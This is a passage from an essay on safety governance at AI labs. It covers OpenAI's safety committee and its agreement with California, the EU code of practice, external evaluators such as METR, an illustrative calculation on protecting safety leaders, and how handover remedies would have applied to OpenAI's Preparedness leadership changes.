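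The committee's powers now also rest on an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. OpenAI's commitments include putting safety before financial considerations in safety decisions (Fortune, 2025). Kolter may attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. OpenAI would find this agreement harder to drop quietly than an internal policy.

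Paul Christiano joined the committee in 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government, so he brings back some knowledge of the company's early safety work. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his role as a senior adviser at the government's AI testing centre, he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI. The appointment therefore limits the government's use of his expertise, which few people have.

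Kolter has chaired the committee for more than two years, so the committee is a good place to keep a lab's institutional memory. But its members work part-time and know only what staff have told them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for a clearer division of labour. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assign responsibility for overseeing the largest risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is effective. Whoever supports and monitors the work must not also run research or product development.

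Neither Mia Glaese, who runs both safety and research at OpenAI, nor a chief science officer like Kaplan would fit that role, though the labs may have given it to other people. The code doesn't set a minimum term or require anyone to approve a removal, so a company could follow it and still change its risk officer every seven months. The code does make the duties harder to lose when someone leaves, because the company must say who has them.

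### Evaluators outside the company

An outside evaluator keeps its knowledge of a lab when the lab's staff leave. METR, which now has assessors in OpenAI's offices, could compare the decisions of a new head of safety with those of the previous one. Its assessors also have less reason than employees to worry about promotion or equity.

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an outsider can contribute. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) had already discussed METR's doubts about the methods behind a risk report in part of a post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Five days after the assessment appeared,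 Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. It is unclear whether METR's findings influenced this.

The same case shows how much control the lab keeps. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. This may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing what it was based on.

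Outside evaluators also depend on staff inside the lab. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, METR's technical contact, within about six weeks of METR's report on the Hugging Face breach. A successor may know less about what METR has already asked and may be more careful about answering. Evaluators also lose staff of their own, they cannot stop a release, and a lab can narrow or end their access.

A company that always chooses its own reviewer could gradually settle on the least demanding one. Anthropic has reduced this risk by requiring its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the company's choice of reviewer. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an external review of a risk report. It would also help if contracts lasted several years and required the evaluator's consent before the lab replaced its main contact during an investigation.

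### The price of protection

Protecting safety leaders also protects the bad ones, and a rough calculation shows how this could cancel out the benefits. Suppose a quarter of new safety leaders are weak, and that this becomes obvious after six months. Suppose also that executives would push out a fifth of the strong ones after a year for objecting too much. When a weak leader is replaced, the successor is strong, but when executives push out a strong leader, the successor is weak. The table gives the average number of months, over a three-year term, that the lab spends with a weak leader after those first six months.

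| Rule | Months with a weak leader |
|---|---|
| Executives decide alone | 3.6 |
| Nobody can remove the leader | 7.5 |
| Directors decide, and are right four times out of five | 2.2 |

In this example, an absolute three-year guarantee does more harm than no protection. Requiring directors' approval works best, but only if they are right more than about two thirds of the time. If directors agree to whatever executives propose, the result is the same as with no protection. The numbers are invented, and weak safety leaders are probably harder to recognise than in the example, but the results support a minimum term with an exception that directors control.

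Disclosure can also make records less candid. A safety leader who expects the public to read their handover file will write a blander one, and staff may leave their doubts out of a decision log if a lawyer could later use it against the company. The British guidance recommends including opinions in a document that the firm keeps to itself. A lab could likewise announce that a handover took place but show the file only to the successor, the directors and perhaps an outside evaluator.

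A duty to publish reasons could also hurt the person leaving. Someone who resigns because of illness, or after a bad performance review, may prefer to say nothing, and a company may delay a necessary dismissal to avoid publicity. This is another reason to require facts about the position and leave personal explanations optional.

### Three remedies applied to one handover

Nothing suggests that anyone forced Joaquin Quiñonero Candela out of Preparedness when he moved in March 2025, so his case is a fair test of how three measures would have worked if OpenAI had already been using them: a British-style handover, approval by the Safety and Security Committee after a private interview, and public notice within five working days.

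The notice would have made the most difference to outsiders. It would have appeared about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, rather than on the day of the release. It would also have named the people taking over each of his duties. Journalists could then have asked before the release who would decide whether GPT-4.1 counted as a frontier model.

The handover file would probably have mattered less. It would have listed OpenAI's outstanding promises, including one to run safety tests on versions of its models specially trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. OpenAI dropped that promise in the new framework it published the next day, and Obsolete quoted the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler criticising the company for "quietly reducing its safety commitments". But Candela had worked closely on the framework and stayed at the company, so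 it is unlikely that OpenAI dropped the promise because it forgot about it.

The directors would almost certainly have approved the move, since he wanted to write code again, but the interview could still have been useful. A few days before his announcement, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days, and the company suggested the report was unfair. Directors who had just spoken to the head of Preparedness would have been better able to judge whether it was.

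The three remedies would not necessarily have produced a safety report for GPT-4.1. Even while Candela was still in charge, OpenAI released its deep research tool that February weeks before publishing its safety report. The remedies also would not have filled his post, which stayed empty for most of a year. OpenAI would have needed something like the Indian rule that banks must plan for succession so that compliance posts do not fall vacant.

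The package might have done more eight months earlier, when OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of the same post without announcing it. It is not publicly known whether he wanted to move. If directors had been required to approve the change, they would have had a reason to ask him.
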